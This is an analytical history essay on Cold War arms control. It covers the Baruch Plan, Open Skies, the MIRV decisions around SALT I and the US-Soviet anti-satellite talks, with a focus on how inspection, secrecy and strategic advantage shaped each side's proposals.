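Abstaining did the Soviet Union little harm, because it could still block the plan in the Security Council. In February 1947, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko said the American proposals aimed at a monopoly, and he accused unnamed people of using continued bomb production to put political pressure on other nations. He also said that removing the veto would violate the UN Charter and would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were likely to cheat.

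The veto was a convenient public reason for refusing, but it is hard to believe it was decisive. As Kihss reported, the commission accepted that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, which needs no Security Council vote. Punishing a power as large as the Soviet Union would have meant war whatever the voting rules. The Soviet position also outlasted the argument over voting. In June 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspections of nuclear facilities, still without international ownership. In November 1948 a draft directive to its delegation dismissed proposed national production quotas as useless without a ban.

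### What the Soviet Union was doing meanwhile

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Soviet spies supplied it with information from the American and British projects. According to an account from the Wilson Center, the programme's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, drew up requests for technical information and judged what came back from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, and from other spies. The intelligence officers mostly carried the data. On 25 December 1946, five days before the vote in New York, Kurchatov's team started the first Soviet reactor. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

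The spying made Baruch's offer less attractive, because much of the American know-how he promised to share at the end of the process was already reaching Moscow. The Authority's surveyors would also have discovered how far the Soviet programme had come and how short of uranium it was. Kurchatov's first reactor depended on uranium that Soviet forces had taken from Germany.

Fear of disclosure could therefore explain both the Soviet refusal and Gromyko's first proposal, which needed no inspectors. But a ban without inspectors would also have removed the American bombs and left the secret Soviet programme running. The wish to catch up with the United States explains more, because the programme came before the Baruch Plan and nothing suggests that gentler inspection would have led Stalin to stop it. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building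 his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American ones. This is a participant's late recollection, but it agrees with the chronology.

Distrust also played a part, and better monitoring could not have removed it. Soviet inspectors could have confirmed whether the United States had dismantled its bombs, but they could not have forced it to do so. By the time the dismantling was due, the Soviet Union would have had no programme of its own.

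### Did the United States want a yes?

Historians disagree about whether the Baruch Plan was a real offer. Those who doubt it point to Truman, whom an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as unwilling to give up the American stockpile and share its secrets. They also point to the threat of sanctions and the clause on the veto, which Baruch added to the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals. In December he pressed for a vote while other delegations were still trying to soften the wording, and the Dutch delegate dropped an idea for a separate vote on the veto. The United States also tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech.

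American officials had a plausible military reason for keeping their bombs until controls were in place. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, American conventional forces were demobilising fast while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Washington saw the bomb as its deterrent and would not surrender it without adequate controls. Bush and Conant's advice that the American monopoly would last only a few years also suggests that Washington had something to gain from a working ban.

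In a telegram from Moscow, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith (1946), called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and an attempt to obscure the real issue, inspection. He suggested that the United States offer to discuss controls on all weapons if the Soviet Union would accept unhampered inspection of military bases and factories. The offer combined the two motives, since Smith would welcome Soviet agreement but also expected a refusal to show the world that Moscow's proposals were empty. He insisted that his government make the offer only if it could do so sincerely, and admitted that he could not judge how the American public would react.

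The Baruch Plan was probably sincere, but only in the sense that the United States would have welcomed acceptance on its own terms. It did little to make those terms acceptable to the Soviet Union. A more generous plan might still have failed, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb.

### The CIA's advice on inspection, 1951

In private, American officials were less comfortable with inspection than their speeches suggested. In 1951 the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, a top-secret estimate, examined a scheme for both countries to count and check all their forces in stages. Its analysts were convinced that the Soviet Union would join in bad faith. They also worried about what Soviet inspectors would learn in the United States. The more thorough the inspection, the harder Soviet concealment would be, they wrote, "but the greater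 would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US" (quoted in Coe and Vaynman).

The analysts recommended releasing the least sensitive information first. They wanted to exclude sensitive research, manufacturing processes and details of new weapons entirely. Inspectors could count weapons and record their types and sizes, but should not examine technical specifications or performance. The analysts recognised that these restrictions would also reduce what the United States learned, but thought the secrecy was worth the loss.

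The analysts expected the early stages of inspection to favour the United States, because the Soviet Union already knew far more about America than America knew about it. They thought later stages would be more dangerous, as inspectors approached the technology in which the United States led. Even with these precautions, they doubted that anyone could stop the Soviet Union from learning things too early. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France nevertheless proposed disclosing and verifying all armed forces and armaments, including atomic weapons, in stages. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal the same month.

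Both governments thus faced the transparency-security trade-off. American secrets were mostly technical, while the Soviet Union also concealed basic facts, such as where its bases were and how many aircraft stood on them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the United States favoured cooperative monitoring because it believed its open society put it at a disadvantage, and that the Soviet Union resisted because it believed its closed society gave it an advantage. The United States most strongly supported the kinds of inspection that would reveal what it did not know about the Soviet Union.

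### Open Skies

Four years later, at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed an exchange of that kind. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other take aerial photographs. He presented this as a way to reduce the fear of surprise attack. It was a confidence-building measure that would not have required either side to give up any aircraft or bombs.

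At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and allow each other to take aerial photographs. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, responded politely, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower after the session that he disagreed with Bulganin and dismissed the proposal as a plan for spying. Khrushchev had some grounds for the charge. Anyone could buy good maps of the United States, while Soviet maps were secret and much of the country was closed to foreigners. The blueprints and photographs would have given American planners a list of targets, and the United States already had more than a thousand bombers that could reach the Soviet Union from American or overseas bases.

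The flights would also have shown how few long-range bombers the Soviet Union had. At an air display in Moscow that month, ten of the new M-4 bombers flew past the crowd. By the usual account, they then circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so that foreign observers counted twenty-eight. American intelligence soon forecast several hundred Soviet long-range bombers by the end of the decade, but the Soviet Union built fewer than two hundred.

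No available Soviet record settles whether the bombers, the targets or a general dislike of foreign observation mattered most in the decision, but the Soviet Union's other proposals give some indication. In May 1955 it had suggested posting international observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they would notice an army gathering for an attack. In November 1956 it agreed to consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing the two alliances in Europe, an area where Soviet ground forces were strong. It still would not open the whole country to photography, which would have revealed its shortage of bombers.

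This pattern fits fear of disclosure better than general distrust, since a government that only distrusted the United States would have had little reason to offer any access. The wish to catch up mattered less directly than in 1946. Open Skies would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building bombers, but secrecy protected the country until it had more of them. Coe and Vaynman found a rare public admission of the problem in a 1959 disarmament proposal at the UN, in which the Soviet Union acknowledged that inspections were necessary but would reveal information harmful to security.

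The sincerity of the American Open Skies offer is again in dispute. Eisenhower said in a later interview that his government had been sure the Soviet Union would refuse it. In September 1955 his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on all earlier American positions, which suggests that Open Skies helped the United States back away from the disarmament terms under discussion that spring. Evangelista concluded from American documents that the United States had not favoured an agreement on those terms.

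Yet Eisenhower had good reason to hope the Soviet Union would accept. His advisers were seriously worried about a surprise attack and could have learned a great deal from aerial photographs. Soviet analysts would have learned mainly numbers, types and locations, the kind of information the CIA had been willing to release in 1951, so Eisenhower could have carried out the exchange at modest risk. The United States had much more to learn from it than the Soviet Union did, which made the offer easy for Eisenhower to make and unattractive to Khrushchev.

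### Photographs without consent

Eisenhower was already preparing to photograph the Soviet Union without its agreement. In November 1954, eight months before the summit, he had approved development of the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above the reach of Soviet fighters. It first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed no M-4s, and American estimates of the Soviet bomber force began to fall.

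Soviet missiles shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, ending the flights over Soviet territory. That August an American satellite returned film that covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 missions together. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, after earlier forecasts of hundreds. Through its own monitoring, the United States had learned much of what Khrushchev refused to show, and satellites later provided a basis for missile treaties.

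The Americans' later use of this knowledge bears out part of the Soviet fear. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric publicly described how far American nuclear forces exceeded Soviet ones. Khrushchev had spent years boasting about his missiles to extract political concessions, and the speech made such boasts much less useful. The United States did not use the photographs to launch an attack, but Soviet leaders could not have been certain in 1955 that it wouldn't.

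### Hiding weakness and hiding strength

Governments that refuse inspection are often suspected of hiding a dangerous weapon, and in 1946 the Soviet Union did have something to hide, because it was secretly building an atomic bomb. Coe and Vaynman cite formal work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may conceal its strength, even at the risk of war, because a rival that knew of it could prepare countermeasures. If the American government had known about Kurchatov's progress, it might have accelerated its own programme or considered destroying his.

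In 1955 the Soviet Union was mainly hiding a shortage. A weak state loses bargaining power if its rival discovers the weakness, and may invite attack. Britain had resisted inspection between the wars because it feared exposing its empty stores, and China may be secretive about its smaller nuclear force for the same reason. A leading state can also have a weakness to hide. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946, and Baruch's staged plan would have let it keep that number secret for some time.

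A state that hides its military weakness encourages its rival to arm against forces that do not exist, although hiding strength may leave the rival complacent. In 1956 Congress voted hundreds of millions of dollars more for the Air Force than Eisenhower had requested, largely because it feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in bombers. The Soviet Union had concealed how few bombers it had, which helped to enlarge the American force it feared.

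## The United States and multiple-warhead missiles, 1968 to 1972

By the late 1960s the United States led the Soviet Union in developing missiles that could carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. Many American diplomats and scientific advisers wanted to ban these missiles before either superpower deployed them, but President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, did not. The declassified American record is unusually full, so historians can compare what officials told each other with what they told Congress and the Soviet Union.

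### Why several warheads reward striking first

President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, in January 1965. The Soviet Union was already testing a simpler device in 1969, which scattered its warheads around a single target. According to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), the US government justified MIRVs as a hedge against Soviet missile defences and as a cheap way to add firepower. The United States was stopping at 1,054 intercontinental missiles, and MIRVs could double or triple the number of warheads they carried without new silos.

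Multiple-warhead missiles were dangerous because of the arithmetic of a surprise attack. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo in case one fails.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 67 |
| Silos it can attack | 50 | 100 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 33 |
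| Missiles the victim has left, if every pair of warheads works | 50 | 0 |

An attacker whose missiles carry single warheads ends up worse off than its victim, but with three warheads per missile it can destroy the whole opposing force and keep a third of its own missiles. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles.

The example exaggerates the attacker's prospects, because both superpowers also had missiles on submarines, which were much harder to find. The attacker also needed warheads accurate enough to destroy silos. At a White House meeting in June 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, said that Poseidon, the American submarine missile designed to carry MIRVs, was not that accurate. The new land-based missile, Minuteman III, was more promising.

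### The 1964 freeze and the wait for parity

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic forces at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Soviet Union, then far behind, refused. President Johnson tried again in January 1967 with a letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who agreed in principle to talk. But when they met that summer at Glassboro, New Jersey, Kosygin stonewalled or changed the subject every time Johnson raised strategic arms. Kieninger concludes that Soviet leaders, in the middle of a huge missile build-up, wanted to negotiate only after they had caught up. In June 1968 Kosygin signalled that he was ready.

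Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1972 agreement to better satellites, which help to explain why Washington could stop asking for inspections. They do not explain why Kosygin held back in 1967, when the Americans were eager to start talks. Soviet leaders agreed to negotiate as their missile numbers approached the American total, which is what one would expect if they wanted to avoid a permanent disadvantage.

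The United States first flight-tested missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) on 16 August 1968. Only after the test did the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve President Johnson's position for arms talks with the Soviet Union. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia later that month prevented Johnson from opening the talks. His instructions to the delegation did not propose a MIRV ban, but required it to refer any Soviet proposal for one to Washington. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the talks, later argued that Johnson would have been willing to ban both MIRVs and missile defences. If he was right, the change of president affected the prospects for a ban, although Johnson had let the tests begin and never had to overrule the Joint Chiefs.

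### A ban that satellites and radar could check

American intelligence could detect a MIRV flight test from a distance, but once the missile was in its silo, nobody outside could tell how many warheads it carried. Spiers (1970) advised in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum, that only highly intrusive random inspections could check a ban on deployment, and that the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse them. He recommended banning flight tests instead, because a country would not trust a weapon it had never tested. He proposed that the ban cover every kind of multiple warhead and that the remaining missile tests be confined to agreed ranges, with advance notice.

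A test ban could work only if it took effect before testing was finished. The United States had conducted seven Minuteman flight tests by June 1969 and planned another twenty-one over the following year.

Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American delegation, had a proposal ready that May. "Stop Where We Are", as he called it, would have frozen missile numbers, missile defences and MIRVs together. When officials discussed it in June, the Joint Chiefs' representative objected that a MIRV ban meant controlling technology, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. Smith replied that the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests also controlled technology. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, he then said that since 1945 Washington had claimed to want arms control but to be unable to trust the other side without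 inspection. He added that satellites and other national means of verification had now removed part of that obstacle, so the government should find out whether it still wanted arms control.

Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff answered that there were systems the United States should not limit even with complete verification. Kissinger's example was a defence against missiles from third countries, but the same principle was at issue with MIRVs. The CIA's representative thought the comprehensive freeze would be the easiest option to verify, because any new test or deployment would be suspicious.

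Some of the military's doubts about monitoring were genuine. At a National Security Council meeting the same month, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested that the Soviet Union could test MIRVs on a shorter-range missile. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, said that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas his satellites searched, though he expected to give timely warning of any cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance. Wheeler also feared that Soviet multiple-warhead tests might already have gone further than American ones, in which case a halt would have kept the United States behind.

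MIRVs were attractive for their military use, not because of monitoring. When Nixon asked at that meeting whether they were important because they could hit additional targets, Wheeler replied, "Targets." The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* also record Nixon saying, "First strike, counterforce can be an asset." (Counterforce means attacking the enemy's weapons.) He called the "Stop Where We Are" proposal a gimmick. He said the Americans should raise on-site inspection in the talks and get something in return if they gave it up.

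Kissinger had given Nixon a more elaborate argument in May, in a memorandum included in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. He warned that a MIRV ban would leave the United States fewer warheads with which to retaliate. He also opposed a ban on missile defences because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate against an American first strike, and he suspected that the size of that retaliation would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. On this reasoning, superiority was useful even if nobody fired a missile. At a council meeting earlier that year, officials had considered "dominance" as one possible strategy, and the State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* mention the hope that it might restore the first-strike capability of 1962.

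The public argument for MIRVs was that the United States needed them to get past Soviet missile defences. Spiers noted that very low limits on those defences would remove the need. The ABM Treaty of 1972 set such limits, but the United States continued to deploy MIRVs. In July 1970 Packard had told Kissinger that the programme would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviet Union kept a missile defence around Moscow.

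Nixon also tried to use the talks as leverage by making their opening depend on Soviet help over Vietnam and other disputes. In October 1969 Kissinger complained that a moratorium on MIRV tests would "run counter to that other game we are playing". The attempt to gain leverage may explain some of the delay in opening the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in Helsinki that November. It explains little about Nixon's handling of MIRVs, because he did not let his delegates raise them even after the talks had begun. He had told Kissinger in October that they were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

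### Two proposals that cancelled each other out

Congress was harder to ignore. In June 1969 forty-five of its members had warned against completing the MIRV tests, and in August the administration's Safeguard missile defence survived in the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. In the spring of 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, calling for an immediate suspension of further strategic weapons deployment. The resolution did not bind the president, but it would now be awkward to go to the next round of talks, in Vienna, with nothing to say about MIRVs. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, Kissinger (1970) asked officials to prepare four negotiating options, one of which banned MIRVs.

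Each side put forward a ban that spring.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American version of the agreement would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had tested a MIRV, while allowing the United States to keep making and storing them. Spiers had written in March that the United States had already tested enough to deploy, with confidence, warheads designed to penetrate Soviet defences. If the agreement had collapsed, the United States would have had a stock of weapons ready to install, while the Soviet Union would have had to begin testing.

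The Soviet version would have required the Americans to stop producing a weapon they had nearly finished testing, while Soviet engineers caught up. The Americans would also have had no way to look inside a factory or under a missile's nose cone. Like Gromyko's proposal of 1946, it would have restrained the leading country while leaving the other free to continue its work.

*Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a briefing paper for the signing of the 1972 agreements, blamed the Soviet Union for the failure. It pointed out that Washington had wanted to ban the activities that were easiest to verify, while Moscow had chosen the hardest and refused inspection. This was accurate but incomplete. The American proposal also demanded inspection, which its drafters knew the Soviet Union would reject, and a ban on flight tests could have worked without it. At a meeting in July 1969, Kissinger had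 wondered whether a test ban needed inspectors. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger added the inspection demand to ensure a refusal, so that the White House could satisfy Congress and keep its missiles. If he is right, the demand was a joker in Nogee's sense. Nixon's earlier remark suggests that it could also have served as a bargaining chip, but he never traded it for a ban on tests. In a later paper, held in the National Security Archive, the president's own arms control advisers pointed out that the United States had never proposed a flight-test ban without inspectors.

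It was also unclear whether the United States could have accepted the inspections it demanded. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for July 1969, Gerard Smith asked how much secret weapons design data Americans would have to show under what he called the "screwdriver" approach. John McCloy, who soon chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, remembered the same difficulty from the years of Open Skies, when the government pressed for inspection, then studied what it would accept at home and was reluctant. McCloy said Soviet obstinacy had allowed the government to pick up "some kudos" without having to decide. In June 1970 he wrote to Nixon that the new MIRV proposal exposed the United States to the charge of being unreasonable.

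A state that makes an offer expecting refusal also runs the risk that the other side will accept. In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting missile defences to Washington and Moscow. Burr thinks Kissinger may have expected a rejection, which would have helped the White House get money from Congress for more Safeguard sites. The Soviet delegation showed interest almost at once, and Laird then worried that news of this would leak and hurt Safeguard's chances in Congress.

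The Air Force began deploying Minuteman III, with three warheads on each missile, in June 1970. Once the Americans had finished their main tests that summer, Moscow had nothing to gain from a ban that covered only testing. No one knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted one a year earlier. Its delegates had not raised MIRVs at Helsinki either, and Gerard Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to raise the subject.

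### What SALT I limited

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I. The treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, and it was still in force when American interest in such defences revived in the 1980s. The Interim Agreement limited the United States to 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to a Defense Department history, with separate ceilings for missiles on submarines. It did not limit MIRVs or the number of warheads.

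Each country monitored the other with its own satellites and similar means, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide launchers. Photographs could show how many launchers a country had because missile silos are large, fixed construction projects and missile submarines spend a long time in the shipyard. They could not show how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement therefore fits the theory that rivals can agree to limit what each can monitor on its own.

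The theory explains the absence of a MIRV ban less well. The State Department, the CIA and Kissinger's scientific advisers judged that flight tests were also visible from outside. The more important difference was which side was ahead. The briefing paper of May 1972 acknowledged that the United States had no plans for more land-based missiles and "no ongoing program but MIRV". The launcher ceilings stopped a Soviet build-up and required the Americans to give up very little, whereas a MIRV ban would have stopped their only ongoing programme.

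*Competitive arms control* (Maurer 2022) finds this pattern throughout the Nixon years and argues that a central purpose of the talks for American leaders was to channel the competition towards areas where the United States was strong. Cameron similarly stresses American beliefs about nuclear superiority. In June 1972, Kissinger told senators that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where America had a significant advantage. His deputy, Alexander Haig, assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the United States would have about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700.

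The Soviet Union also sought an advantage. In December 1970 it proposed settling missile defences first and leaving offensive weapons for later. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, this would have let it continue modernising its missiles.

*Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the Pentagon's SALT delegate Paul Nitze, argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted an agreement before the 1972 election and cared little about its details. Nixon did say in private that he could not care less about SALT. But he cared enough about one detail to forbid his negotiators to discuss it, so the election explains why he wanted an agreement better than it explains what he kept out of it.

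### The cost of a short lead

Several officials had warned that the American lead would not last. In June 1969 Gerard Smith's agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, the SS-9s. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 accurate warheads, about three for every American silo. Spiers expected the United States to pull ahead in the early 1970s and the Soviet Union to exploit its bigger missiles later in the decade, since the SS-9 could lift seven times as much as Minuteman. He expected an expensive arms race that would make neither side more secure.

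The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, about four years after the Americans. It was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. In March 1973, less than a year after reassuring the senators, Kissinger told the new head of the SALT delegation that even equal numbers of MIRVs would not help, because "that just makes it a first strike world again".

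Nixon and Kissinger tried to preserve the American lead in MIRVs by treaty. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* gave Nixon three options in the spring of 1973, and Nixon approved seeking a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union with no MIRVs on land-based missiles and let the United States keep those it had. Brezhnev flatly rejected it in May. Kissinger privately called the American position on MIRVs so cynical that it embarrassed him to present it. In March 1974, he offered the Soviet Union a higher total of missiles in exchange for fewer MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal MIRV limits.

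These failures bear on Coe and Vaynman's reply to Maurer and Cameron, that a government seeking superiority should still want to gain it with little sacrifice. In principle, the Soviet Union could have accepted inferiority in MIRVs in return for something else. But once its own MIRVs were nearly ready, it had little reason to give them up, and Kissinger had little to offer. He considered giving up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine in exchange for concessions. The United States could not gain superiority with little sacrifice in 1973, and in 1969 the White House had not tried to find out what the Soviet Union would give for a ban.

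Coe and Vaynman's argument is stronger as a criticism of the policy than as an explanation of it. A government that expected its lead to last only four years would have had good reason to prefer a ban. Nixon and Kissinger had the forecasts but expected American technology to stay ahead. By one measure it did, because the United States still had more strategic warheads in total when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. The United States lost the safety of its own silos, although Pavel Podvig, the source of Kieninger's figures on the Soviet build-up, disputes this in "The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't".

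In November 1974 Brezhnev and Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, on land and at sea. That limit was higher than the total number of land-based missiles the United States had. A few days later, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

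## The United States and weapons in space, 1977 to 1986

When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, the Soviet Union had a weapon that could destroy satellites and the United States did not. Carter asked for talks, whereas Nixon had avoided limits on multiple-warhead missiles while the United States was ahead. By 1984 a new American anti-satellite weapon was nearly ready for tests in space, and Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, was declining to negotiate. The wish for advantage would produce this pattern, but Carter and Reagan also held different views of arms control, so the timing alone does not prove that advantage was the cause.

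### Satellites to protect and satellites to destroy

The United States had been the first to test a weapon against a satellite. In 1959 a missile launched from a B-47 bomber passed within 20 miles of an American satellite, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. During the 1960s the Army and then the Air Force kept nuclear-armed interceptors on Pacific islands. The Air Force formally retired the last of them in 1975. Day argues in *Sword and shield* that the programme ended because the weapon was of limited use.

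The Soviet interceptor went into orbit, drew close to its target and exploded, and it did not need a nuclear warhead. The Soviet Union tested it from 1968 to 1971 and again from 1976 to 1978. The second series worried American officials because the US armed forces increasingly depended on satellites for communications, reconnaissance and navigation.

American officials wanted to protect their own satellites but also to be able to destroy the Soviet satellites that could guide attacks on American forces in wartime. A ban on anti-satellite weapons would help protect American satellites, but it would also prevent the United States from attacking Soviet ones. Carter pursued both aims. In March 1977 he announced that he had proposed to Moscow that both countries give up the ability to destroy observation satellites, and in the same month the Defense Department said it was speeding up its military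 space programmes. The main American project was a small interceptor that an F-15 fighter would carry to high altitude and launch straight at a satellite, as a New Zealand newspaper, the Press, reported in *Kremlin satellite-killer test soon* (1980).

Before the talks opened, Carter's advisers ordered a study of whether to accept the Soviet lead in a treaty or to let both sides keep testing until they were closer to equal. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* also mentions their doubts that existing American intelligence could verify a treaty. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wanted to keep open the option of flight tests by 1981. Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski, reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Brown argued the United States could not be confident in an interceptor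 it had not tested against targets in space.

### Three rounds of talks

American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in January and February 1979, and in Vienna from April to June 1979. They discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons and a promise not to attack each other's satellites. As a first step, the Americans proposed suspending weapons tests for a year.

The United States had no interceptor to test before about 1981, so a short suspension of testing in 1979 would have held back only the Soviet Union. An indefinite ban, however, might have left the United States permanently behind. Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons*, conclude that Washington in effect asked its diplomats to win Soviet concessions without offering anything equivalent.

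The Soviet delegates repeatedly asked that a ban cover the Space Shuttle, the reusable American spacecraft then approaching its first flight. The State Department historian's *Preface* lists this demand, along with the difficulty of defining an anti-satellite weapon, as an obstacle in the talks.

The Soviet request had a technical basis. To repair a satellite, a spacecraft has to match its orbit, approach slowly and take hold of it, which also puts it close enough to break an antenna or push the satellite off course. The Americans replied that the Shuttle would never serve as a weapon, but Vaynman and Volpe found that U.S. officials struggled to devise a way for the Soviet Union to confirm this. Inspectors could have searched the cargo bay for a bomb, but this would not have settled the question because the Shuttle could disable a satellite with its ordinary equipment. The Americans similarly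 worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites.

By May 1979 the two delegations were stuck on a different question, whether a country could attack a satellite that was committing a "hostile act". The Soviet side wanted an exception allowing this. *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* (Buchheim, 1979) describes an argument about it in Vienna, where Buchheim headed the American delegation. His Soviet counterpart, Oleg Khlestov, said that a country might need to counter a hostile satellite within minutes or hours, whereas withdrawing from the agreement would take weeks or months. Buchheim replied that he could not take seriously a danger that turned overnight into a monster able to devour Cleveland in one bite. He said that nobody could build such a weapon in a day, and that the United States would have time to raise it with Moscow first.

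Some of the satellites Moscow had in mind were not weapons. In March, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance gave the example of satellites that broadcast directly to viewers, which the Soviet Union might call illegal (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*). He also thought Moscow feared having to spare a nominally American satellite that China was really using. Vance suggested a general reference to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, a right the United States might itself want to invoke against the existing Soviet interceptor, but he would not go further. On 17 May he told the Soviet ambassador that an exception for hostile acts would make the agreement "hollow" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

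Vaynman and Volpe argue that the talks had stalled well before the end of 1979 because peaceful spacecraft were hard to tell from weapons. The Shuttle dispute supports their argument better than the May documents do. The delegations had begun a joint draft, and Vance reported progress on the test suspension and on which satellites to protect. Neither the suspension nor a promise not to attack satellites required inspections, and the main remaining dispute was over when a country could break that promise.

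The third round ended in June without an agreement. Each side was to tell the other when it was ready to resume. Neither formally refused to continue, but neither gave that notice. According to Yungblud and Zboyev, the governments first waited for ratification of SALT II, the new treaty on long-range nuclear forces, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December then ended the prospect of further talks.

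### The Soviet draft treaties

The Shuttle first flew in April 1981. That August the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent the United Nations a draft treaty banning weapons of any kind in orbit, including on reusable piloted spacecraft. William Stearman of the National Security Council staff agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's performance had probably prompted the proposal. He wrote in a memorandum, now in the Reagan Library's *Science/Space, etc* folder, that the Soviets typically sought arms control when they saw the United States "forging ahead", and he gave SALT I as an example.

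The 1981 Soviet draft treaty covered only weapons stationed in space. Both countries could have kept and tested interceptors launched from the ground or from aircraft, including the existing Soviet one. A second draft, in August 1983, would have banned all anti-satellite tests and required the destruction of existing systems. But it would also have banned the military use of manned spacecraft. The Shuttle launched American reconnaissance satellites, so Washington was unlikely to accept that clause. It resembled the "jokers" in the disarmament proposals of the 1950s, which were clauses the other side was expected to reject, although Moscow might have traded it away in negotiations.

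The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on either draft. American experts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union wanted a treaty or only propaganda. The Office of Technology Assessment set out both possibilities, noting that Moscow might plausibly want limits in a field where the United States could excel. Refusing to negotiate left the question open and helped Soviet propaganda. Many non-aligned governments, and much of the public in allied countries, blamed the United States even though only the Soviet Union had a working weapon.

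### Was a test ban verifiable?

In a letter to Congress on 31 March 1984, Reagan wrote that formal negotiations would not be productive until the government had found practical solutions to several problems (Reagan Library, 1984). He cited the difficulty of verification, the variety of threats to satellites, and the danger from Soviet satellites used for targeting and reconnaissance.

The report that came with the letter argued that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might help, but the report warned that "disclosure of information" could create "an unacceptable risk". Theorists later described this transparency-security trade-off in almost the same words, and Vaynman and Volpe use the report as evidence that space technology had entered the "dead zone".

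Critics wanted to limit tests before the technology advanced. Pike (1983), of the Federation of American Scientists, urged the two countries to resume negotiations because the opportunity would gradually close over the next two years, when the United States planned to test its new and considerably better interceptor. A test against a satellite is much easier to detect than a hidden capability, and American intelligence had followed both series of Soviet tests without inspectors. In 1984 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests against objects in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union or another foreign power had conducted one. This condition made sense only if the United States could detect a foreign test.

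A test ban would still have left the Soviet Union with an interceptor that it had tested at least 18 times, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*. Soviet crews could also have practised approaching other spacecraft while claiming to rehearse docking, and the Reagan administration feared that an attack could be disguised the same way. But such practice would not have tested the whole weapon against a target, which Brown had considered essential.

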